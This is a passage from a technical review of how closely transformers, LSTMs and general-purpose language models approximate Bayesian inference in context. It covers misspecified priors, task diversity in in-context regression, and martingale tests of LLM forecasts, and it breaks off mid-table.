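The paper attributes these results to what each task requires. For the bijections, a network only has to keep track of which of the 20 outputs have appeared. In the hidden Markov task, it has to update its belief as the hidden state changes, using the probabilities from the start of the sequence, and the LSTM did no better at this than the MLP. Recall is difficult with a fixed-size memory because the network must store all 16 pairs before it has any information about which ones it will need. The transformer reached 100% after 12 passes through the training data, while Mamba came close after 30.

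The LSTM probably failed on the hidden Markov task because of its training, since a belief over five states is only five numbers and the LSTM had 256 memory cells in each layer. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their results describe what each architecture achieved under standard training, and that better initialisation or more tuning might narrow the differences between architectures.

### Longer sequences and a second transformer

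The most accurate result in the paper comes from a transformer with 2.68 million parameters, trained on hidden Markov sequences of 20 observations. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a variant without attention in the top two layers, and tested both models on longer sequences.

| Observations | Full transformer: entropy error (bits) | No attention in top two layers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
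| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

At 2.5 times the training length, the full transformer's error is almost 400 times as large as at the training length, though still small compared with the 2.32 bits of entropy in a uniform forecast over five outcomes. The averages suggest that the error rises more abruptly after position 20 than the paper reports. The paper describes smooth growth with no jump there, and concludes that the network learned a general updating rule. If the first 20 positions are as accurate in the longer sequences as in the short ones, the average error over positions 21 to 30 must be about 0.037 bits, some 500 times the average over the first 20. The error may jump because the network learns a separate embedding for each position, and the embeddings past the training length are never trained.

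The variant's error of 0.0016 bits on 20 observations, the training length, would pass most tests, but its forecasts on 50 observations are useless. Testing only at the training length can therefore miss failures that matter for rollouts, which can easily run longer than the training sequences.

The transformer in the table of architectures has an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task, about 650 times the error of 0.000075 bits here. These are two different networks of nearly the same size. Agarwal and colleagues describe the more accurate one as "task-optimized" and say they chose the other, which has 2.7 million parameters, to make the comparison between architectures fair. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, since five training runs gave almost the same error curves.

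The second transformer weakens the paper's claim that transformers perform exact Bayesian inference. The accurate network shows that a transformer of this size can come extremely close to the exact answer, but an ordinary attempt to train one may produce an error hundreds of times larger. This gap also makes the comparison with Mamba hard to interpret, because Mamba's error is half the second transformer's but 320 times the accurate one's.

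### Structure that the network has to discover

In the hidden Markov task, the network receives the rules of each source and infers only its current state. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tests whether a network can also infer the rules. It compares the network with "informed Bayes", a Bayesian forecaster that knows how the sources were generated but not the parameters of the current one. It reports regret, which is the expected extra log loss compared with a forecaster that knows those parameters. The Bayesian also has some regret. For example, after heads, heads, tails from the 0.8 coin, its regret on the next flip is 0.052 bits. The network's gap to Bayes is its regret minus the Bayesian's.

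The simplest source is the coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8. A two-layer transformer with 117,000 parameters, trained on this source, had a total gap of only 0.0017 bits over 256 predictions, with a standard error of 0.0013. On the same data, it needed 2.293 fewer bits over the 256 predictions than a network trained on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. The exact calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits between the corresponding Bayesian forecasters.

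The other sources are Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. In the "product" source, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of coordinates with eight values each, and the two coordinates change independently. A forecaster given this structure has to learn two 8 × 8 tables, with 112 free parameters in total, instead of a 64 × 64 table with 4,032. When the same token always stood for the same pair, two-layer networks learned to use this structure. Their gap was largest after 32 tokens, at 0.124 bits, and fell below 0.01 bits after 1,024 tokens. They also needed about as much data as informed Bayes to bring their regret below a given target. In twelve comparisons, the two reached the target at the same tested length or one step (about 20%) apart.

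The task becomes much harder when the assignment of tokens to pairs is hidden and changes with every sequence. Feder and Urbanke tested this with 16 tokens, each standing for a pair of one two-valued and one eight-valued coordinate. Informed Bayes sums over all 259,459,200 distinct assignments. A second Bayesian forecaster ignores the pairs and treats the source as an ordinary Markov chain, so it performs as a network would without discovering the structure. The table gives the regret after 1,024 tokens for two training runs.

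| Forecaster | Training sequences | Regret, run 1 (bits) | Regret, run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Bayes, ignoring the pairs | n/a | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Informed Bayes | n/a | 0.038 | 0.038 |

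The two-layer networks stay close to the forecaster that ignores the pairs, even with four times as much training. Over the whole sequence, informed Bayes loses 27.5 bits because it isn't given the assignment. The two-layer networks with less training lose 105 to 108 bits more than informed Bayes, and the eight-layer networks lose 8 to 10 bits more than it does.

Feder and Urbanke suggest that this task needs depth because the calculation has several stages, each using the results of the one before. A network must first count which tokens follow which, then compare these counts to find tokens that share a coordinate, and then pool the evidence from tokens that belong together. More training can't make up for missing capacity. Quadrupling the data reduced the two-layer network's gap in run 1 only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, while doubling it for the eight-layer network reduced the gap from 0.0057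 to 0.0024 bits.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of depth, because the eight-layer networks are also wider, have 48 times as many parameters as the two-layer ones, and were trained on a different schedule. Chance also affects the results. The two four-layer networks with the longer training had the same design and were trained on the same number of sequences, but one ended with almost twice the regret of the other.

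Gaps peak at intermediate lengths in several of the tests. Even the eight-layer networks have a gap of about 0.02 bits after 256 tokens, roughly ten times their gap after 1,024. According to Feder and Urbanke, this happens because the posterior is close to the prior at first and close to certainty at the end, and both are easy to imitate. In between, the network has to weigh many plausible hypotheses accurately. An agent that has spent a short time in a new environment is in this intermediate stage.

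Two further sources gave similar results. In the "shared-base" source, certain tokens tend to be more likely whatever precedes them, much as some words are common in any text. The gap for two-layer networks after 64 tokens was as large as 0.22 bits, and using eight layers and more training reduced it to below 0.007 bits. In the other source, each sequence came from one of three families, and the network had to infer which. A four-layer network was within about 0.005 bits of informed Bayes after four tokens.

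### Predicting how a network will behave in new tests

A network could match informed Bayes on familiar data and still behave differently in other situations. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out how informed Bayes would behave in four further tests and compared this with the behavior of networks whose weights stayed fixed.

In the mismatch test, they took a network trained on the 64-token product source and randomly permuted the labels of the tokens in each test sequence. The forecasters still read each token as its old pair of coordinates, but these coordinates no longer change independently. The regret of informed Bayes then approaches

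H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

Here U and V are the coordinates read from the current token, U′ and V′ are those of the next, and H is conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains. The first two terms give the lowest possible loss for a forecaster that treats the coordinates separately, and the last gives the loss for one that knows the source. For one set of sources, the difference is 2.237 bits, which more data cannot remove because no hypothesis in the prior matches the new source. After 1,024 tokens, informed Bayes had a regret of 2.299 bits and a two-layer network had 2.309 bits. With the original labels, the network's regret was 0.066 bits.

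In another test, one or both coordinates of the source get a new transition table after 256 tokens, and the forecasters are not told. Informed Bayes treats the coordinates separately, so its total regret is the sum of its regret on each. A change adds the same amount on either coordinate, so changing both adds exactly twice as much as changing one. At 1,024 tokens, a single change added 0.173 bits to the network's regret and a double change added 0.350 bits, close to the predicted 0.345.

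Any forecaster that treats the two coordinates separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so it is evidence that the network uses the structure but not that it updates correctly. Total regret is a stricter test, and with two new tables it was 0.416 bits for the network and 0.417 bits for informed Bayes. 768 tokens after the change, both still had more than six times the regret they would have had without the change. They adapt slowly because their prior gives no probability to a source that changes, so they treat the old data as evidence about the new tables.

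The unseen-context test measures predictions made just after a token first appears, when there is no direct evidence about what follows it. In the shared-base source, the rest of the sequence still shows which tokens are common. In one setting, after 64 tokens, informed Bayes used this to beat a uniform forecast by 0.799 bits, and an eight-layer network beat it by 0.793 bits. In a control source without a shared preference, the best forecast is uniform, and a network trained on that source came within about 0.0005 bits of it.

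The copying test is meant to show when it becomes worthwhile to expect that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on ordinary sequences and another on shuffled copies, which keep the frequency of each token but not the order. The difference between their losses measures the value of order. In one source where order helps, this value was 0.263 bits after 64 tokens for the networks and 0.262 bits for the corresponding Bayesian forecasters. In a source where order carries no information, looking for patterns made the predictions of both the network and informed Bayes slightly worse, but after 32 tokens the networks' predictions worsened about twice as much.

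Agreement was poorer for coin flips. Feder and Urbanke took a network trained on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 and tested it on a coin whose bias changes from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. At one point, the network's regret was 0.17 bits below that of informed Bayes, but by flip 256 it was 0.03 bits above. Departing from Bayes can help when the prior is wrong, as it did here for a time. Long sequences with nearly equal numbers of heads and tails are rare in training, so the training loss barely constrains the network's predictions on them. The network trained on all possible biases, however, stayed within 0.009 bits of its Bayesian counterpart.

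### Full posteriors and universal predictors

The tests so far compare forecasts of the next observation. Reuter and colleagues instead sample from the posterior over latent variables. They simulate pairs of latent variables and datasets, then train a transformer to turn random noise into latent values that fit a given dataset. They use flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity v(z, t, data) for each point z at each time t between 0 and 1. Starting from a random point at t = 0 and following dz/dt = v(z, t, data) until t = 1 gives an approximate draw from the posterior.

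They tested this on generalised linear models (an extension of linear regression), factor analysis and mixtures of Gaussians. These posteriors usually have no exact formula, so they compared the network's samples with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method whose samples approach the true posterior as it runs. The two sets were very similar, and the network's samples were better than those of several variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. Fan reports that one measure was whether a classifier could tell the two sets apart, and that the network often stayed close to the reference when the test data differed from the training data. These results extend the evidence to harder problems, but a comparison with an approximate reference cannot show that the errors are as small as those in the coin tests.

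In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) studied much broader priors. They trained networks on random "tree sources", in which the number of earlier symbols that matter depends on what those symbols are. They compared the networks with context-tree weighting, an efficient method for averaging over all such sources. Feder and Urbanke report that both transformers and LSTMs reached its loss, which is further evidence that the LSTM's failure on the hidden Markov task was not a general limit of LSTMs. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tried to approximate Solomonoff's mixture over all programs, but this mixture is incomputable, so there is no exact forecast to compare with.

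### Equal losses from different calculations

Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the loss of exact inference does not establish that a network computes a posterior. In their hidden-assignment task, for example, the eight-layer networks are too small to sum over 259 million assignments for each prediction, so they must reach nearly the same forecasts another way. Such a shortcut may fail outside the training distribution.

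*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, by Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), describes such a failure. Each sequence contains segments from several systems, with a label before each segment naming its system. A system is a point in five dimensions that moves by the same unknown rotation or reflection at every step. There is no noise, so six observations of a system are enough to predict the rest exactly. When a label reappears, the network has to resume predicting that system from where it stopped.

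A 12-layer transformer with 2.4 million parameters learned to resume systems fairly accurately. When Daniels and colleagues replaced the final label with another system's, the first prediction was wrong but the later ones hardly changed. The network used the label only for the first prediction. After that, it identified the system by comparing the latest observation with the earlier segments. This usually works because the observation fits only one of them.

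They then made all the systems pass through the same point when the segment resumed, so the label still identified the system but the observation did not. With two systems, the squared error of the second prediction rose from about 0.01 to about 1. The next observation identified the system again, but the prediction after it was still much worse than usual, so Daniels and colleagues conclude that the network is "clearly not a Bayes optimal predictor". Accuracy also fell in ordinary sequences as the number of systems grew, except for the first prediction after a label.

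All of these networks are small, and most of their data is synthetic. Feder and Urbanke use at most 64 symbols and 26 million parameters, and some of their baselines come from a single training run. Agarwal and colleagues use networks of two to three million parameters for their main tests and at most five hidden states, and they leave open whether the same mechanisms arise in large models trained on natural text. Feder and Urbanke also point out that a network can imitate informed Bayes only if the training data come from a stable family of sources, because otherwise informed Bayes does not exist.

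## What happens when the world is not one the training data covered?

A Bayesian forecaster can only choose among the hypotheses in its prior. If none of them is true, exact inference can settle on a wrong answer and stay there, and a network that imitates exact inference will make the same mistake, as Feder and Urbanke showed with relabelled sources. However, some networks predict well on new tasks because they depart from the exact Bayesian forecast for their training tasks.

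### A fair coin that the prior leaves out

Suppose the forecaster who allows only the biases 0.2 and 0.8 meets a fair coin. The odds in favour of 0.8 are still 4^(heads − tails). With a fair coin, this difference is a random walk, which goes up or down by one with equal probability at each flip. Its typical size grows with the square root of the number of flips, and a difference of four is enough to push the posterior above 99%. After 100 flips, there is a 76% chance that the forecaster is more than 99% sure of one of the two wrong biases. The walk always returns to zero eventually, so the posterior keeps swinging from one bias to the other, but the share of flips on which the forecaster is unsure shrinks over time.

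When the coin is fair, a forecast of 0.2 or 0.8 has an average loss of 1.32 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for the correct forecast. The forecaster's expected extra loss therefore approaches 0.32 bits per flip as the number of flips grows. The forecaster is also overconfident, because its own forecasts imply an expected loss of only 0.72 bits per flip. The table compares it with a forecaster whose prior makes all biases from 0 to 1 equally likely.

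| Flips seen | Extra loss on the next flip, bias 0.2 or 0.8 (bits) | Extra loss, any bias equally likely (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.206 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.282 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 0.309 | 0.0007 |

Both forecasters start with the correct forecast of 0.5. The first gets steadily worse as it sees more flips, while the second's extra loss soon shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of flips.

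### The closest hypothesis usually wins

The fair coin is a special case because both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If the coin's bias is 0.6, the KL divergence from the truth is 0.151 bits for the 0.8 hypothesis and 0.551 bits for the 0.2 hypothesis. The difference is 0.4 bits, so each flip adds an average of 0.4 to the base-2 log odds for 0.8. After 100 flips, the log odds average 40, which corresponds to odds of about a trillion to one. The forecaster then assigns nearly all its probability to 0.8, and its log loss averages about 0.151 bits per flip more than if it used the true bias.

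The same argument works for any two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂:

log [P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D)] = log [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | h₁) / P(xᵢ | h₂)]

If the observations are independent draws from a true distribution p, the average term in the sum tends to KL(p ‖ h₂) − KL(p ‖ h₁). With a finite list of hypotheses, the posterior therefore concentrates on the one closest to p in KL divergence, and the prior only affects how long this takes. In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Nagler (2023) proves a version of this for much broader priors, showing that under regularity conditions the posterior predictive converges to a closest hypothesis even when p lies outside the prior.

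It also remains true that the Bayesian's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most log₂[1/P(h)] bits, because the proof doesn't assume that h is true. On the fair coin, the Bayesian with two hypotheses loses at most one bit more in total than someone who forecasts 0.8 every time. But the bound doesn't guarantee good forecasts when every hypothesis on the list is bad.

### Regression with the wrong noise

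The convergence result has exceptions. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, note that the strongest theorems of this kind require much stricter conditions than the theorems for a correct model. They give an example in which Bayesian regression performs very badly even though one of the hypotheses it considers is good.

In the simplest version, each data point has an equal chance of being one of two types. Either x is drawn evenly from between −1 and 1 and y is random noise around zero, or the point lies exactly at (0, 0). The hypotheses are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all with the same noise variance at every x. The true variance is not constant, but the closest hypothesis, the flat line y = 0, still gives the correct average of y at every x. The prior favours simple polynomials, yet the posterior moves to more and more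 complex ones as data come in. With 100 points, the posterior average curve clearly overfits.

The exact points cause the problem because many different wiggly curves pass close to (0, 0) but differ elsewhere. Averaging these curves gives a forecast that is narrow at x = 0 and wide at other values. This forecast resembles the real noise better than any single hypothesis on the list. It can therefore have a lower log loss than the closest hypothesis, even though it predicts the mean y poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen consider standard Bayesian inference fine for someone who cares only about log loss, but in their example it fails on squared error and underestimates its errors.

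Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments use up to 50 or 100 input variables, of which only four matter. Standard Bayes eventually recovers from the wrong noise assumption, but it needs far more data when there are 100 variables. When the assumption is correct, the extra variables make no visible difference. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that standard Bayes would never recover with infinitely many variables, though they don't prove this. They admit that they chose the example to cause problems for standard Bayes, and they leave open how often real data behave this way.

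Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

P(h | D, η) ∝ P(D | h)^η P(h)

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and η = 0 ignores the data. The SafeBayes method tests several values of η by running through the data in order. At each step, it computes the expected log loss of forecasting the next point with a single hypothesis drawn from the current posterior. It then chooses the η with the lowest total loss. Forecasting with single hypotheses removes the advantage of mixing them. In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4. In the main experiments, it did far better than standard Bayes when the noise assumption was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right.

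Lowering the learning rate does not help the forecaster with the fair coin. At η = 0.5, each head doubles the odds instead of quadrupling them, but the posterior still ends up concentrated on one of the two wrong biases. SafeBayes helps when the hypotheses include a good one but the posterior does not concentrate on it.

### Learning tasks that were not in the training data

A network's prior comes from its training tasks, so a network trained on only a few tasks should fail on new ones, like the forecaster with the fair coin. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a set of eight weights, w. The network sees up to 16 pairs of an input x and a target y = w·x + noise, with noise variance σ² = 0.25, and predicts each target from the earlier pairs.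 The researchers drew M tasks from a standard Gaussian distribution and trained the network only on these, with fresh inputs and noise for every sequence. They then tested it on the same M tasks and on new ones from the Gaussian.

They compared it with two exact Bayesian forecasters. The memorising forecaster has only the M training tasks in its prior. It estimates w with a weighted average of them, Σ cᵢwᵢ, where

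cᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The generalising forecaster uses the whole Gaussian as its prior. Its estimate is the ridge regression solution, (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y hold the earlier inputs and targets. The posterior mean minimises squared error, which is the training loss, so the memorising forecaster has the lowest possible training loss.

With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer matched the memorising forecaster and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorising forecaster still did much worse. The transformer did better on new tasks because it did not minimise its training loss, which was higher than the memorising forecaster's.

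Raventós and colleagues tested whether more training makes the network memorise by doubling and quadrupling the number of sequences while keeping the same tasks. More training brought the network closer to the memorising forecaster below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. A smaller, four-layer network had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not move the threshold.

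A model can do better by departing from the memorising forecaster because the training tasks leave large gaps between them. For these tasks, KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between weights, so with enough examples the memorising forecaster settles on the nearest training task. Even with 32,768 training tasks, the Gaussian density implies that the nearest one is a squared distance of roughly 0.8 from a typical new task, and this distance equals the forecaster's extra squared error per prediction once it has settled. Ridge regression has an average extra error of at most 0.33 after 15 examples, and more examples would reduce it towards zero.

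Imprecise storage of the training tasks does not seem to explain the network's performance on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each task in the memorising forecaster's prior with a small Gaussian cloud, whose width they chose to give the best results on new tasks. The network still outperformed this forecaster. It also scaled better to larger problems. The number of tasks needed to fill the gaps between them grows exponentially with the number of weights, but the network's threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 weights to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32.

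Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. Making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, which suggests that limits on a network can help it generalise. It is unclear whether a general-purpose language model is above or below such a threshold, because there is no agreed way to divide its training text into tasks and count them.

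### A trade between loss and complexity

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, since it departs from the Bayesian forecast for the training tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a Bayesian explanation at a higher level. They treat the memorising and generalising forecasters as two hypotheses about how to predict, and training as evidence that shifts weight between them. The network's forecast is then

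w_M × (memorising forecast) + (1 − w_M) × (generalising forecast), where w_M = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

In their notation, η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising, and has nothing to do with the learning rate of Grünwald and van Ommen:

η = γN^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising forecasters on the training data. K_G and K_M are their complexities, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data for each forecaster as far as they can. The memorising forecaster has to include the list of tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

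Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The memorising forecaster has the lower training loss, so the loss term grows with training and may eventually outweigh the complexity term. The network then switches to memorising and loses some of its ability to solve new tasks. The crossover comes at

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the training needed to reach the crossover. More tasks also make the two forecasters more alike, which reduces the difference in loss and delays the crossover further, or may prevent it entirely if there are enough tasks.

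Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on linear regression, a classification task, and an urn task in which the network predicts the colour of the next ball. In each setting, they fitted α, β and γ to part of the results and predicted the rest. Averaged over many combinations of network width, sequence length and task dimension, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions and matched 92% of the classification networks' answers. On the urn task, the rank correlation was 0.97. The crossover time grew faster than the number of tasks, as the formula predicts, although the last two crossovers they observed did not occur at the predicted times.

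The formula conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' claim that more training above the threshold only brings a network closer to ridge regression. On the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. The two findings may be compatible because the studies used different measures. Raventós and colleagues measured the network's distance to each forecaster separately and located their threshold by the distance to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues combined the two distances into a relative measure. Training that reduces a network's other errors can bring it closer to both forecasters at once. The relative measure can then shift towards memorising even as the distance to ridge regression falls.

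Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian if one assumes a preference for simple forecasters and a slow build-up of evidence. The second assumption departs from Bayes' rule, which would multiply the difference in loss by N instead of γN^(1−α). In effect, the networks raise the likelihood to a power that shrinks during training, which resembles the repair for misspecified regression more than standard Bayesian inference. The preference for simplicity is also partly fitted, since its parameter β falls as networks get wider.

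The weights also depend only on training, not on the sequence the network is reading. Suppose a network gives equal weight to a memorising forecaster, which considers only coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and a generalising one, which allows any bias. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the memorising forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.80 and the generalising one gives 0.55, so the network forecasts 0.67. But these 100 flips are about two million times as probable under the generalising forecaster, so a Bayesian who started with equal weights would now forecast 0.55. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and checked their formula only on sequences from training tasks, and they leave new tasks for later work. Their results therefore support a Bayesian interpretation mainly for familiar tasks.

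### Why more context may not remove bias

Prior-data fitted networks, which learn from simulated datasets, face a related problem when a real dataset is larger than any they trained on. Nagler studied TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tabular data that trained on datasets of up to about 1,000 examples. TabPFN keeps improving on larger datasets, but it was not trained to match a posterior predictive distribution at those sizes. Nagler therefore splits its error into variance, which comes from the particular sample of data, and bias, which remains after averaging the network's forecasts over many samples.

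Variance falls if each example has less influence as the dataset grows. Attention ensures this when the inputs are bounded, because its weights add up to one and no single example can keep a large share of the total. Nagler proves that for a one-layer transformer, the random part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in the dataset, whatever the network learned in training.

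Bias is harder to remove. To become unbiased for a rich enough class of functions, a network must eventually base its forecast at a point x only on examples close to x. Standard attention can't exclude the distant ones, because each weight is proportional to the exponential of a matching score, and bounded inputs give bounded scores. If the scores lie between −1 and 1, no example can have more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. When 1% of the examples are close to x, they get at most 7% of the attention, however many examples there are.

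Nagler tested this on simulated data with five input variables, in which the probability of one class rises and falls as a sine wave. TabPFN's variance fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, but its bias stopped falling at about 1,000 examples. When he gave the network only the examples nearest to each test point, about 60 out of 10,000, the bias kept falling beyond 1,000 examples and the variance was only slightly higher. Coin flips don't have this bias problem, since every flip is equally relevant to the next. The theorem covers a single layer, but Nagler expects it to carry over to deeper networks because they use attention in the same way.

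### Guarantees for an average world and for a single one

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, ask when a pretrained transformer is as accurate as any method can be on large samples. They study estimates of a single quantity, such as the average effect of a medical treatment, when much else about the population is unknown. Statisticians usually derive a correction for each such quantity. Yan and colleagues instead train a transformer to output an estimate and its variance, using simulated populations with the true value as the label. The posterior mean and variance minimize the expected loss.

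The transformer provably gives efficient estimates, which have the lowest possible variance on large samples, and 95% intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time. This requires a prior that is nearly flat over distances of the order of 1/√N, where N is the sample size, so that it doesn't bias the estimate. The prior's complexity K, roughly the number of ways in which its populations can differ, must grow with N so that the prior can approximate any population, but slowly enough that K³/N tends to zero.

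The test populations may differ from the simulated ones, but the χ² divergence between their distributions must stay bounded. This divergence is Σ ν²/π − 1, where π is the distribution of simulated populations and ν is the distribution of test populations. The bound limits how often populations that were rare in training can appear in the tests. If the divergence is 3, a group of populations that made up 0.01% of the training data can make up at most 2% of the tests, so a network that does badly only on that group will still do well on average.

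This guarantee holds for most populations drawn from ν, but not necessarily for a particular one. In the average case, the number of simulated datasets has to grow slightly faster than K². To guarantee efficiency for one fixed population, Yan and colleagues need about exp(CK² log N) datasets, for some constant C. With K = 5, N = 1,000 and C = 1, K² is 25, while exp(CK² log N) is about 10⁷⁵. They also prove that any such guarantee needs exponentially many datasets if it must cover every network with a nearly minimal training loss. A particular trained network may do much better, but we can't tell this from its training loss alone. An agent acting in one unfamiliar environment is closer to the fixed-population case than to the average case.

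Yan and colleagues also tested their network on records of 747 premature infants, with simulated outcomes so that the true treatment effect was known. Neither the records nor the outcomes came from the network's training simulator. The network's average error was 0.055, compared with 0.069 for CausalPFN, another pretrained network. A third pretrained network, Do-PFN, had an error of 1.256, about seven times the error from subtracting the average outcome of untreated infants from the average for treated infants. The theory does not directly explain the network's low error, because it assumes a nearly flat prior that grows with the sample, while the simulators in the experiments have more specific priors. Yan and colleagues suggest that the information in these priors may help the network on small samples.

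## Do general-purpose language models update beliefs by Bayes' rule?

General-purpose language models usually shift their forecasts in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but often by the wrong amount. Models that write out their reasoning before answering do much better, and can compute simple posteriors exactly when the prompt gives the prior and the likelihoods.

General-purpose language models are harder to test than networks trained only on coin flips or regression, because nobody knows what prior a model has learned from its training text. Without the prior, researchers can't compute the exact Bayesian forecast and measure how far the model's forecast is from it. Some studies instead check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, as a Bayesian's must be under any prior. Others state the prior in the prompt, or supply so much data that the prior hardly matters.

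### Feeding a model its own predictions

One consistency test uses the martingale property: if someone feeds a forecaster's own sampled predictions back to it as data, its forecast should not be expected to drift. After n observations D, this means that

P(xₙ₊₁ = x | D) = P(xₙ₊ₖ = x | D), for every k ≥ 1

In the two-coin example, after the flips heads, heads, tails, the forecast probability of heads is 0.68. If we draw the next flip from this forecast, there is a 0.68 chance of heads, which raises the forecast to 0.765, and a 0.32 chance of tails, which lowers it to 0.5. The new forecasts average 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, so there is no drift. If a forecaster overreacted to the simulated head and moved to 0.8, its average forecast would drift up to 0.704, even though it had seen no new flips of the real coin.

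Every Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable has this property, so a forecaster that lacks it can't be such a Bayesian. But passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster learns from the data, because one that always predicts 0.5 also passes.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to language models. Their motivating example is a clinical trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. The company running the trial uses a language model to fill in the other 50, then uses the completed data to decide whether to stop early. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates patients, the decision depends partly on data the model made up.

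In the main experiment, Falck and colleagues showed the models 50 flips of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and had them generate many continuations. They checked whether the average of the simulated flips changed along a continuation, and whether each flip was as strongly related to distant later flips as to the next one. They compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian who initially considers every bias equally likely. The models were Llama 2 and Mistral (7 billion parameters each), two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

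With continuations of 25 flips, most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 flips, the models fell outside the range more often. They did worse on numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. After 100 observed numbers and 50 simulated ones, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

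Small errors are more likely to occur in long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept the continuations fairly short and removed outliers. A planner's rollouts are continuations of this kind, so they have the same problem.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models became more certain as they saw more real flips. After n flips, a Bayesian's uncertainty about the bias is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. The larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate and also did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the martingale tests with coins. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow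 requests, may explain the difference. All of these models first appeared in 2023 or earlier.

### A prior that allows the world to change

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. One reply is that a model trained on text has no reason to treat data as exchangeable, because order matters in most documents. For example, a list of wins and losses on a web page may come from a team that is improving. A Bayesian who thinks the source of the data may change will fail the martingale test.

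Suppose that someone secretly swaps the two coins with probability 0.1 before each flip, and that the agent's current belief that it holds the 0.8 coin is 0.8. Its forecast of heads is 0.644 for the next flip but only 0.519 for the tenth flip from now, because each possible swap moves the belief towards 0.5. Because these forecasts differ, the agent fails the test even though it follows Bayes' rule. A model that fails the test could therefore still be Bayesian, but that would not make its forecasts accurate. In the clinical trial, the design guarantees that the order of patients carries no information, so a model whose forecasts allow for change over time will still give the wrong answer.

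Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, propose a specific form for this departure. Their forecaster gradually forgets. Before each new observation, it raises its current posterior to a power γ between 0 and 1 and rescales the result:

p′(h) ∝ p(h | D)^γ

It then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation as usual. With γ = 1, old observations keep their full weight. With γ = 0.9, an observation made ten steps ago has 35% of the weight of the latest one, and the total weight of all past evidence never exceeds that of ten fresh observations. SafeBayes, the repair for misspecified regression, also reduces the weight of the evidence, but equally for old and new observations.

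Forgetting helps when the world changes. The table shows typical forecasts of heads for a coin whose bias switches from 0.8 to 0.2 after 50 flips. Both forecasters start by treating all biases as equally likely.

| Flips seen | Bias on the latest flips | Bayes, assuming a fixed bias | Forgetting, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
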